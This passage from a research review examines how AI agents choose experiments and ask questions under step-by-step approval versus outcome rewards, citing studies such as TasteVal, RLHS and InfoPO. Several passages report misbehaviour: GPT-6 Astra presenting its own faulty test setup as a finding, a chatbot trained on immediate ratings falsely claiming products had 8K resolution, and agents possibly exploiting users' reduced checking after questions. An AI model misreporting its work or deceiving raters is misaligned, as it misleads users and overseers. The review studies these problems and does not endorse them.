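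Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did carry out this kind of check. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a language-model project within a topic the researcher had chosen. Experts had proposed 19 of the projects, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method.

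Expert reviewers had already rated the ideas for an earlier study. For the new study, 58 reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing who or what had proposed them. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
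| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, although with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance. The larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is much less likely to be due to chance.

The reviewers' comments suggest why this happened. Before execution, reviewers often assumed the proposed method would work. One wrote that the value of a project was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". After execution, reviewers could see weak results, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that earlier reviewers had mostly overlooked. Six of the AI ideas were also executed without their planned human evaluation, which was too expensive or slow, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

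These reviewers erred mostly by overrating the machine's proposals, not by rejecting good ones. Nobody had trained the model to please them, and training it on their ratings could well have made the problem worse. An overseer who knew about this bias could subtract about two points from each AI idea's overall score, but that would not help her choose among the AI ideas. The correlation between the AI ideas' overall scores before and after execution was −0.09, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, compared with 0.16 for human ideas.

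With so few projects, the true correlation for the AI ideas could plausibly be as high as 0.3. The final scores are also imperfect measures of an experiment's value. Methods that work score higher, but an experiment can also be worth running because it shows clearly that a method doesn't work.

Experts may agree with each other about a proposal without being able to predict its outcome. Anthropic's TASTE, a benchmark of judgement about AI safety research, consists of 92 pairs of proposals, with the better one in each pair chosen by experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. But it looked for pairs that people would agree on, so agreement is probably lower for proposals in general. The benchmark measures only agreement with the researchers, so a model could score well by learning their shared mistakes.

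### Forecasting what an experiment will show

An overseer who can predict an experiment's result learns little from it herself. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well language models predict such results. They collected 1,173 machine-learning experiments that people and models had proposed, and asked other models to predict each experiment's score from its description and the scores of earlier experiments in the same project.

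Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results. The best models have an error of roughly 0.4, which closes about half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

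These figures are for models, so they don't show how well a human overseer would forecast the same experiments. They suggest that an AI assistant could give her useful predictions, but that she should not yet refuse an experiment just because the assistant predicts the result with high confidence.

The agent's own forecasts may be more useful to an overseer. If the agent predicts a score within a narrow range and its past predictions were accurate, it will probably learn little from the experiment. In one version of the TasteVal experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn made Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results. The model often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. It used computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently as before, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes no improvement. An overseer could score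 such predictions with a proper scoring rule, as long as vague forecasts didn't earn the agent more approval.

### When the machine chooses better experiments

TasteVal is designed mainly to measure how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them, separately from how well it writes code. The model describes an experiment in words, and a second AI agent, the same in every run, implements it and reports the results. The model then chooses the next experiment. Each run has up to 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI models. The eight tasks include selecting training data and defending a model against malicious prompts.

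Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts per task. They compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed roughly 17 hours of computing time to match a result that took the expert 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert.

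The figure gives a rough idea of how much time a very cautious overseer could lose. If she were as good as the best expert and blocked every experiment she wouldn't have chosen herself, the model's advantage would disappear, and the project would take about 40 hours instead of 17. A typical expert would slow it down more. An overseer who blocked only experiments that seemed pointless would lose less, but TasteVal doesn't show how much less, because no expert had to approve the model's choices. Automated monitors checked only that experiments followed the rules.

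The models' experiments would probably not have looked strange to an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the models' official submissions, and none contained a component new to the research literature. The more efficient runs mostly combined published methods, as did 72% of the human experts' solutions.

So an expert might have had little reason to refuse these experiments. The models' advantage seems to have come from choosing well among options that an expert would find reasonable. With such options, an overseer is more likely to fail to pick a valuable experiment than to refuse it. The models in TasteVal received a score after each experiment, so they did not depend on an overseer's ratings.

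Reliable scores are also much easier to get in TasteVal than in most research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts in this comparison still had the scores. The evidence that models choose better experiments than experts is weakest when results take a long time to arrive, which is also when stepwise approval is most attractive.

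### Tests that experts still do better

In the strongest human attempts in TasteVal, the experts began by repeating the same training run to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another of Anthropic's models, rarely repeated experiments this way. A repeat is almost purely an information-gathering action, because its purpose is to show whether an earlier improvement was real, not to improve the solution.

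An overseer could therefore notice that the agent needs to run this repeat, even if she is worse than the agent at choosing experiments overall. She would have to be able to request tests as well as approve or refuse the agent's proposals, because the agent would never have proposed this one.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found a similar weakness when it gave models tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models can suggest promising research directions but have trouble turning them into practical experiments. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on response length that 22% of runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

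An overseer who understood the experiment could have caught this mistake beforehand by checking whether the limit was high enough, even without knowing what GPT-6 Astra was unsure about. Requiring approval in advance is a good way to catch flaws like this, and it could prevent useless tests.

Newer models also fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's standard for its employees. This result is compatible with Opus 5.5's success in TasteVal, because every task in TasteVal has a clear score to improve, and Hong and colleagues had found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones that call for judgement.

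The gap can be large when a project needs a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch evaluation in which models tried to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently discovered. The models had never seen that technique, and their best attempts achieved 15% of its improvement in performance, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. For such work, a good human researcher may still judge better than the agent which experiments to run, and refusing some of its proposals could save money.

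An overseer who gives some of that judging to another model can't assume it would reach the same verdict as she would. Evans reports that automated ratings of research ideas, including those from leading language models, agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. This disagreement doesn't prove the models wrong, because experts' ratings predicted results poorly in the study by Si and colleagues.

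## Whether training on step judgments makes models ask and test less

Experts' ratings are poor at predicting which experiments will prove useful, but that doesn't show how a model changes when developers train it on such ratings. MONA's experiments can't show this either, because their agents had nothing to find out. The closest evidence comes from chatbots that can ask the user a question, models trained on a score for each reasoning step, and robots that people watch or train.

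### Why a rater may prefer an answer to a question

Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences. A rater reads a conversation, compares several possible next replies and picks the best, and training makes the model more likely to reply that way. A clarifying question is a small information-gathering action. It uses up one turn, and it improves a later reply that the rater never sees.

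Suppose ten people ask a chatbot who won last year's football championship. Six mean American football and four mean soccer. Naming the American football champion satisfies six of them, while first asking which sport they mean can satisfy all ten. But if the ten people vote on the two replies, the direct answer could win by six to four, because those who meant American football see the answer they wanted next to a question that doesn't answer theirs.

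The rater already knows what she meant, much like an overseer who already knows the legal limit for the laser, but her mistake is easier to correct. Once she sees the question, she can recognise that her request was ambiguous and answer in seconds. So she could see the question's value, but the rating procedure never requires her to consider it.

### Rating a question by what happens next

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this procedure was why models of the time usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant. They let each conversation run one more exchange before labelling it. The model asks its question, the user replies, the model answers, and the label depends on whether that answer is the one the user expected.

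Zhang and colleagues started from questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have several correct answers depending on what the person meant. For each correct answer, they simulated a user who wanted it, using a language model to write the user's replies. They scored a clarifying question by the share of these users who ended up with the answer they wanted. They scored direct answers the same way and preferred them in a tie, so that the model wouldn't learn to ask needlessly.

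In the main comparison, three small models each proposed six clarifying questions per query. One version of each model was trained on labels from the simulated exchanges, and another on scores from an existing reward model that had learned from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Both versions always asked a question first. The table shows how well the final answers matched what the users expected, on a scale from 0 to 100.

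| Model | Before preference training | Trained on single-reply scores | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Every version asks a question, so the differences come from which question each one asks. The result is evidence that a score based on the question alone did little to select questions that would separate one meaning from another.

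The comparison is imperfect because the reward model had learned from general conversations, while the simulated labels relied on known answers to the same kind of query as the test. Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring the simulated exchanges by how probable the model found the expected answers. For Llama 2 this gave 27.2, slightly worse than the single-reply scores, so looking one exchange ahead was not enough by itself.

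The experiment also doesn't show whether training on single-reply ratings makes a model ask less often. When models could choose between asking and answering, training on simulated outcomes made all three ask more. Llama 2 went from asking on 12% of queries to 56%. But each model was compared with itself before preference training, and no version was trained on single-reply ratings to choose when to ask. After training on simulated outcomes, Llama 2 was better than chance at recognising when it could safely answer directly (62% against 55%), but barely better than chance at matching people's judgements of which queries were ambiguous (54% against 52%).

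Shah's suggestion that an overseer see an action's immediate consequence before rating it works in much the same way. It is practical here because the reply takes seconds and the dataset already contains the answers, so a simulated user can supply it, whereas a simulated bolt supplier would not know the tempering temperature.

*When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a similar method that also plays out the conversation. It scores the final answers and records which of the missing details the model's questions covered, which comes close to rewarding the model for getting the information itself.

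### Preference training and conversational grounding

Grounding is linguists' term for what speakers do to make sure they understand each other. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) looked for three signs of it: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and short acknowledgements such as "I see". They gave GPT-3.5 the beginnings of real conversations about emotional support, language teaching and charitable donations, and compared its next message with what the human supporter, teacher or fundraiser had written. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain one of these signs.

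To look for the cause, they trained another model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and saved ten versions during each. Training it to imitate example conversations had no measurable effect on how well it agreed with people about when to use grounding. Preference training reduced that agreement more the longer it continued, with correlations between training length and agreement of −0.70 to −0.89.

That finding is more about the timing of grounding than the amount, so an overseer who only counted this model's questions would miss most of the damage. In the emotional support conversations, follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages to 16% after preference training, while clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, a change within the margin of error. Shaikh and colleagues found the same pattern in models that other researchers had trained on real human feedback. Depending on the training algorithm,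 the average rate of grounding fell by 7% or 12%, while agreement with people about where it belonged fell by about 40%.

In the preference data, preferred replies did contain questions less often than rejected ones (13.8% versus 18.4%). But the preferences were synthetic, and these figures include every question, whether or not it was worth asking.

Shaikh and colleagues think that people who compare single replies tend to agree on qualities such as accuracy and relevance, and so favour replies that respond to the request immediately. This fits the idea that judging replies before seeing their results causes the harm, but the experiment can't distinguish that from raters simply disliking questions. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask follow-up questions didn't help much. The share of its messages containing them rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%, and where it asked them still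 agreed poorly with where people did.

### When asking is worth the trouble

A rater who marks down a clarifying question may be right. In *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied requests that Amazon's voice assistant had flagged as ambiguous, for example because it could not tell whether someone had said 15 or 50 minutes. They estimated that only about 23% of these requests needed a question. In most of the others, the assistant's first guess would have satisfied the user. They labeled the requests with a model that used what the user said next, so these labels also depended on the result.

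Some models ask too little. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues studied logs of real conversations and found that language models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and sixteen times less likely to make a follow-up request. *Let Me Clarify* (October 2026) still describes clarifying behaviour as rare in practice.

Newer measurements show mistakes in both directions. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, gave models ambiguous requests from a simulated user with a hidden intention and allowed up to five questions. They scored the whole conversation:

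reward = 1 if the model identifies the intention, otherwise 0 − cost of the text it writes − penalties for unhelpful questions

They then compared each model with a planner that has access to the available questions and what their possible answers would reveal. On their scale of normalised regret, 0 means the model did as well as the planner and 1 means it did no better than if it had answered immediately.

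| Model | Questions per conversation | Intention identified | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 | 0.002 | 39% | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1.20 | 79% | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.38 | 84% | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.14 | 80% | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 4.08 | 74% | −4.24 | 8.75 |

K2-V2 almost never asks questions and usually misunderstands. K2-Think V2 asks roughly four and still does worse than GPT 4.1, which asks roughly one. Even the best model in this group misses more than half of the value that good questions could have added, though the group includes none of the leading models of late 2026.

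In a smaller test on product recommendations, none of the three models did clearly better than answering immediately. Grok 4.1 Fast asked almost three questions per conversation and ended with a slightly negative reward.

Ta and colleagues didn't compare training methods, so their results can't show whether preference ratings caused any of this. The results do show that a single tendency to ask less doesn't adequately describe current models. They also suggest that rewarding every question to correct a suspected bias is risky, because it could produce a model like K2-Think V2.

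### What people think of being asked

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence against the idea that raters who favour direct answers simply dislike waiting. In the study, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation.

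The people who answered questions were more satisfied (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9) and felt the assistant understood them better. They found the questions took little effort and rated their usefulness at about 8 out of 10. The researchers had chosen these questions carefully, and each offered just two options, so people may be less patient with questions a model generates.

The participants gave these ratings after they had seen the recommendation, whereas a rater who compares single replies judges the question before seeing one. This suggests that the timing of the judgement is more to blame than impatience, although no experiment has had both kinds of rater judge the same questions.

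Rating after the result also had a problem, because the assistant's questions made people less careful. Some recommendations, such as a lock that would arrive after the installation deadline, broke a requirement the participant could see. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also spent about 55 seconds reading, compared with 81 for the others. They were more likely to let a mistake through if it concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%, compared with 43% for other mistakes).

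An agent trained on users' satisfaction at the end of a conversation might therefore learn to ask questions partly because people who have answered them check less. This is only a possibility, since Zheng and colleagues did not train anything. But it is a reason to score the final answer against something more reliable than the user's satisfaction, such as the known answers Zhang and colleagues used.

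Raters most likely undervalue clarifying questions because they judge them one exchange too early. A rater could usually work out why a question matters, and looking one reply ahead lets her see much of the value she would otherwise miss.

### Steps that correct a mistake

Byrnes exempts research inside the sealed environment from his objection, because the overseer there rates only the proposal the agent's thinking leads to. That exemption does not apply when the agent is trained with a process reward model, which scores every step of a written solution, so a detour in the reasoning can lose reward directly.

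A model that tries one approach to a mathematics problem, notices that it fails and switches to another has run a kind of test, which can be useful. Many process reward models don't reward this. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a partial solution as wrong once it contains an error, and every longer version of that solution then counts as wrong too, even if a later step finds and fixes the error.

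The rule made sense when models rarely noticed their own mistakes, because whatever followed an error was usually wrong. Models that reason at length now often correct themselves. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three process reward models on solutions that all reached the right answer. Some solutions contained no errors, while in others the model writing the solution made an error and then corrected it. They measured how often each reward model classified the solutions as correct.

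| Reward model | No errors | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

This information was visible, because the correction is in the text. The reward models had mostly learned from data in which nothing after the first error could count as right. Yang and colleagues changed the labels so that a step counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. A reward model trained on these labels was better at judging individual steps. When it chose one of 64 attempts at each problem in a standard mathematics test, its choices were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best existing reward model.

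The wrong step itself still loses credit under these labels, which is reasonable if it was a slip but less so if the model was trying something out. A common automatic method has a model continue a solution several times from a given step and counts the step as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer, so a step with a recoverable error can still be labelled correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats such cases as labelling mistakes and uses a language model to detect when a solution succeeded only because a later step revised an earlier one. These stricter labels should help a reward model find errors, but as a training reward they could also discourage attempts that fail in an informative way.

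### Credit for changing the chance of success

An alternative is to score a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer, whether or not the step itself is correct. This also seems to punish failed attempts. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem if it carries on, but it stops to check a special case. Half the time, the check supports its approach and the chance rises to 90%. The other half, the check exposes a flaw and the chance falls to 50%. A check that exposes a flaw therefore loses 10 points of credit, even though its purpose was to find flaws.

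But the first kind gains 30 points, so checking gains 10 points on average and training would favour it. This requires accurate estimates and enough attempts of both kinds in training. The averaging doesn't help under a rule that never lets a solution recover from an error.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, built a reward of this type. They argue that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer, so scoring steps for correctness is the wrong aim. Their reward for a step is:

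progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

They add this, multiplied by a constant, to the usual reward for a correct final answer. Measuring the change in the chance of success matters because a good starting position can make a bad step look good. In one of their examples, a step that lowers the chance by 5 points from a promising position would beat one that raises it by 20 points from a poor position, if the model compared only the chances of success after each step.

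Estimating the chance of success after a step requires a model to finish the solution from there, and Setlur and colleagues show that the choice of model matters. They use a second model, the prover. If the prover is so capable that it can succeed from anywhere, no step changes its chance of success, so all steps score roughly zero. The same happens with a very weak prover, because it fails from everywhere. The most useful provers are in between, and can even be weaker than the model being trained.

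In Farquhar and colleagues' fourth way of constructing approval, the overseer finishes the task herself. This has the same weakness if she already knows what the agent needs to find out. Setlur and colleagues' result suggests choosing an overseer who knows about as much as the agent does, even if a better expert is available.

With a suitable prover, training needed five to six times fewer samples than training on final answers alone, and accuracy rose by more than 6%. The models also solved some hard problems that the original model couldn't solve even with a very large number of attempts. So rewards for individual steps can increase exploration. But these rewards come from finished solutions and known answers. A trained scorer predicts the progress of each new step, so it works like an overseer that judges steps before the outcome is known but has learned from past outcomes.

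*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier, simpler scheme for partial credit. It gives full reward to any solution with a correct answer, and gives failed solutions more reward if they have a larger share of correct steps before the first error. A model therefore loses no reward for a wrong turn if it still reaches the correct answer.

Removing the final answer from the reward altogether seems to be worse. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that a model with half a billion parameters, trained on step rewards alone, often wrote steps that looked plausible individually but contradicted each other. When the final answer made up 10% of the reward, a measure of the reasoning's validity rose from 0.22 to 0.60. A model this small is a poor guide to how a leading one would behave.

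None of these studies compares how often the same model checks its own work after training on step scores and after training on answers, which is the comparison most relevant to Byrnes's argument. DeepSeek's model began to verify its work when only the final answers counted, but nobody trained a matching version on step scores. The evidence so far is that many step scorers undervalue recovery. They do so because their labelling rule ignores it, not because of delay or private uncertainty.

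### People who train and watch robots

Human trainers don't always punish a detour. In 2008, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a system in which a person watches an agent and rewards or punishes its actions as they happen. The agent learns to predict these reactions and picks the action it expects the person to like best, without considering reactions to later actions. This is close to using approval as a training reward, except that the trainer has usually just seen the action's immediate effect.

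People used TAMER to teach an agent to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. The car first has to reverse away from its goal to build up speed. A trainer can reward reversing because she understands its purpose, so an agent that considers only her next reaction can still learn to do it. But the agent has nothing to discover except how the car moves, and the trainer can see the whole track.

Trainers may judge an agent's actions less favorably when it already does well. James MacGlashan and colleagues showed in 2017 that people's feedback on an action depends partly on how the learner currently behaves. Praise for improvement resembles the progress reward and can help a beginner. But if a competent robot tries something that looks worse than its usual method, a trainer who reacts to the apparent decline would discourage the attempt, however much the robot might learn from it.

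In online surveys published in 2020, Nick Walker and colleagues showed people videos of a robot that interrupted its task to do something unrelated. Viewers recognised this as curiosity but thought the robot less competent. The effect was smaller when the robot acknowledged or explained the detour.

The explanation helped, which suggests that viewers had disapproved partly because they couldn't tell what the robot might gain. But it helped only partly, and the remaining disapproval could come from dislike of delay or a fair judgement that the detour was pointless. The viewers weren't training the robot, so their opinions didn't affect what it did next. To separate these causes, researchers could show some viewers the robot later using what it had learned, and then use both groups' ratings to train it.

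## Rewarding a test after its result is in

An overseer who can't tell beforehand whether a test will be useful could wait for the result before rating the test. She could judge the test in hindsight, or reward the agent for how much it learned from the test. She could also reward only the outcome of the whole project and rely on training to determine which tests helped.

### Judging with hindsight

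*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that help people choose products. A user might need a television with 8K resolution but know only what the chatbot tells her. When the researchers trained a chatbot on ratings that simulated users gave right after the conversation, the ratings rose but the purchases got worse. In one example, the chatbot said two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

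The researchers then delayed the rating. A language model first simulates what follows the conversation, such as the user buying the television and finding out whether it has 8K resolution, and the evaluator then rates the chatbot. They trained both versions and tested them on 200 people. The usefulness score is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

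| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning how the purchase turned out | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People who rated the chatbots immediately could not tell the good one from the bad one. Rating them in hindsight solved this problem, which is the same one as non-selection.

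Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead, because nothing the chatbot says affects what the simulation shows. But an overseer can value a test correctly only if the simulation contains the real answer, as theirs did in the product specifications. For the email to the bolt supplier, the overseer would have to wait for the real reply.

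### Reward for information gain

Instead of asking how a test turned out, an overseer can ask how much it taught the agent. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a set of possible answers with probabilities p is

entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p), in bits

A test's information gain is the amount by which it reduces entropy. Suppose the agent thinks the legal limit for its laser is equally likely to be any of four values, which is an entropy of 2 bits. A free summary that rules out two of them leaves 1 bit, so its gain is 1 bit. The full standard gives the exact limit, so its gain is 2 bits. An agent that already knows the limit starts at 0 bits, so it would spend the $225 on the standard and gain no information. The reward therefore depends on the agent's private uncertainty.

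The other common measure is the rise in the probability the agent gives to the right answer:

gain = log₂ (probability of the right answer after the test / probability before it)

If an agent's beliefs are well calibrated, both measures have the same average, but they can disagree about a single result. Suppose the agent gives the right answer a 50% chance, and a misleading document lowers this to 10%. The agent's entropy falls by 0.53 bits because it is now fairly sure of something false, while the second measure gives −2.32 bits. If a better document then raises the chance back to 50%, entropy rises by 0.53 bits and the second measure gives +2.32 bits. The second measure is therefore better, but using it requires someone to know the right answer.

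Rewarding certainty alone can destabilise training. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that when a model's certainty was optimised directly, accuracy rose at first, but training eventually collapsed. Using certainty only to weight the model's attempts relative to each other was more stable.

### Language models that earn reward for each question

Several groups have trained language models using the rise in the probability of the right answer as a reward. Wang et al. (2026), in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, gave a search agent this reward after every search, along with a reward for the final answer. They report that this method consistently beat strong alternatives.

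In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models to play 20 Questions, where the agent has to find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. After each reply, they measured the probability the model gave to the secret word and rewarded any increase. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way won 33.7% of its games, compared with 24.4% after training without this reward and 13.3% before either kind of training. It also learned more quickly to ask fewer questions and to stop repeating itself.

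The skill carried over to tasks the model had not trained on. In a murder mystery where it could ask for information, it found the culprit 28.5 percentage points more often than the model trained on outcomes. In simulated customer service, it outperformed that model by about 11 points.

But a controlled comparison was less favourable. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with four methods on the same questions and documents. Rewarding only the final answer gave the best average accuracy in three of five settings, while Wang et al.'s method, which rewards information gain, was best in none. With one model, the two methods were almost equally accurate (49.5% for final answers alone and 49.1% for information gain), but the agent trained with Wang et al.'s method searched 3.0 times per question instead of 1.7. With a weaker model,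 Wang et al.'s method reached only 29.7% accuracy, compared with 45.5% for final answers alone, probably because the weaker model's probabilities did not reliably reflect what it had learned.

Zhao and colleagues think the extra searching happens because the reward for information dominates whenever the final answer is wrong. An agent that is rewarded for each new fact, with no penalty for searching, has little reason to stop. In the 20 Questions experiment, by contrast, the agent also lost reward for every turn.

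### Reward for the final outcome only

Outcome feedback can teach an agent to run useful tests without anyone having to measure the information they provide, but only over many attempts. Suppose that buying the laser standard raises profit by $4,775 when the agent needs it, while everything else in a project makes profit vary by about $50,000. Distinguishing the effect from chance would take roughly 900 projects with the purchase and 900 without it. That many trials is practical for a programming agent with simulated tasks, but not for a company that designs a few lidars a year.

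Rewarding outcomes can also reward tests that found nothing. Zhao and colleagues found that 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions depended on documents missing from a widely used collection. The model trained on final answers still got 1,697 of these questions right at least once, apparently by remembering or guessing. Training then strengthened whatever searches the model had made.

More attempts may not help if the agent makes poor use of what it learns. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to question a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis. The reward rose, but the questions didn't become more informative. To see how much the model relied on the patient, they replaced every reply with "Unknown". This lowered its score from 41.25 to 30.5 before training, but only from 61 to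 55.5 afterwards, which shows that the improvement largely didn't depend on asking questions.

Zou and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. A model that can't use a good answer gets no benefit from a good question, so training doesn't reinforce asking it. Without good questions, the model gets few useful answers to learn from. They broke this loop by marking each question according to whether the reply revealed anything new, and shifting credit within each attempt towards the informative questions. In a task about guessing a user's preferences, this raised the success rate from 18% to 32%, and to 80% when they also marked whether the model had updated its beliefs in the right direction. With 30% of the marks reversed at random, the model still did better than when trained on outcomes alone.

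This finding complicates Byrnes's contrast between approval and outcomes. Outcome feedback doesn't automatically teach an agent to gather information, and rough judgements of individual steps can help. But these judgements came after the reply, so they don't show that an overseer could have identified the good questions beforehand.

### Surprise without learning

Some rewards for curiosity don't measure what the agent learned. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) illustrates this with a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the display, or it can keep the display on. The display shows digits that depend on the agent's buttons and colours that change at random. In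 either case, the agent will hear the alarm if it rings.

The agent already knows how the display works, so it learns nothing by watching. But each random colour is as unpredictable as a coin flip and gives the agent 1 bit of surprise, however long it watches. An agent that maximises surprise therefore skips the inspection, and an agent that seeks rarely seen observations does too. An agent that seeks influence over what it will observe next also skips it, because the buttons control the digits.

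Viteri and colleagues also examined rewards for changes in belief. In another example, the agent can learn four unknown yes-or-no facts at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. One reward adds up how far each probability moves at every step. The agent receives 1.875 for learning all four facts together but 3 for learning three in stages (1 for each), so it is rewarded more for learning less. Measured by information gain, the four facts are worth 4 bits and the three are worth 3.

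| What the agent earns reward for | Choice at the alarm machine | Choice between the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely seen observations | Display | Not examined |
| Surprise | Display | Not examined |
| Influence over later observations | Display | Not examined |
| Total movement of its probabilities | Inspection | Three in stages |
| Information gain | Inspection | Four at once |
| Improvement in its Brier score | Inspection | Four at once |

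These choices at the alarm machine assume that the agent gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones or, when observations are rare, that it counts rewards over a long but limited period.

Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain and the Brier score never favour a strictly less informative course of action if there are finitely many possibilities and the agent gives each some chance of being true. The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many possibilities, as at the alarm machine. If the agent adds up its rewards forever without discounting them, inspecting and watching earn the same total. The analysis assumes that agents maximise their reward perfectly, so it shows which rewards are sound in principle but not which ones work well in training.

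### Information that changes no decision

A reward for information gain, like BoMAI's rule for handing over to its mentor, also counts facts that nobody needs. For example, the overseer who gives the new design a 10% chance of working gains 0.105 bits on average from the 80% accurate test, although neither result would change her choice.

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a question only if the reply affects what the agent does next. It calculates how probable the agent's actual next action was given the reply, then replaces the reply with "No information found" and calculates the probability again. The larger the difference, the larger the reward. A question about the supplier's holiday schedule would get almost no reward if the agent would have drawn the same bolt without the reply.

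This reward also gives some credit to what Kong and colleagues call "honorable failures", where the agent asks the right questions and then makes a mistake in the task. Outcome feedback gives these the same score as attempts where the agent never asked. Early in training, in between 31% and 81% of the groups of attempts at the same task, every attempt had the same outcome, so comparing outcomes within those groups taught the model nothing.

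But a reply can change an action for the worse, so the researchers combine this reward with one for the final outcome. Across their tasks, one model's average score was 0.455 with both rewards, 0.312 with the information reward alone, and 0.267 without training. They also checked whether the agent had learned to ask vague questions that produce long replies. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 59% were targeted questions and 12% were generic. The researchers' method reduces the information reward when outcomes already distinguish good attempts from bad ones. When they removed that reduction, generic questions became much more common.

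Looking only at the next action still misses the value of some tests. A reply from the bolt supplier may matter ten steps later, and the first of two weak tests may change nothing by itself.

### Good tests with disappointing results

For the agent that gives the new design a 40% chance of working, a perfect test is worth running even if it lowers the payoff by 0.1. If the design works, the agent switches to it and gains 0.4 after subtracting that 0.1. If it doesn't, the agent keeps the proven design and is 0.1 worse off, so the test will look like a waste 60% of the time.

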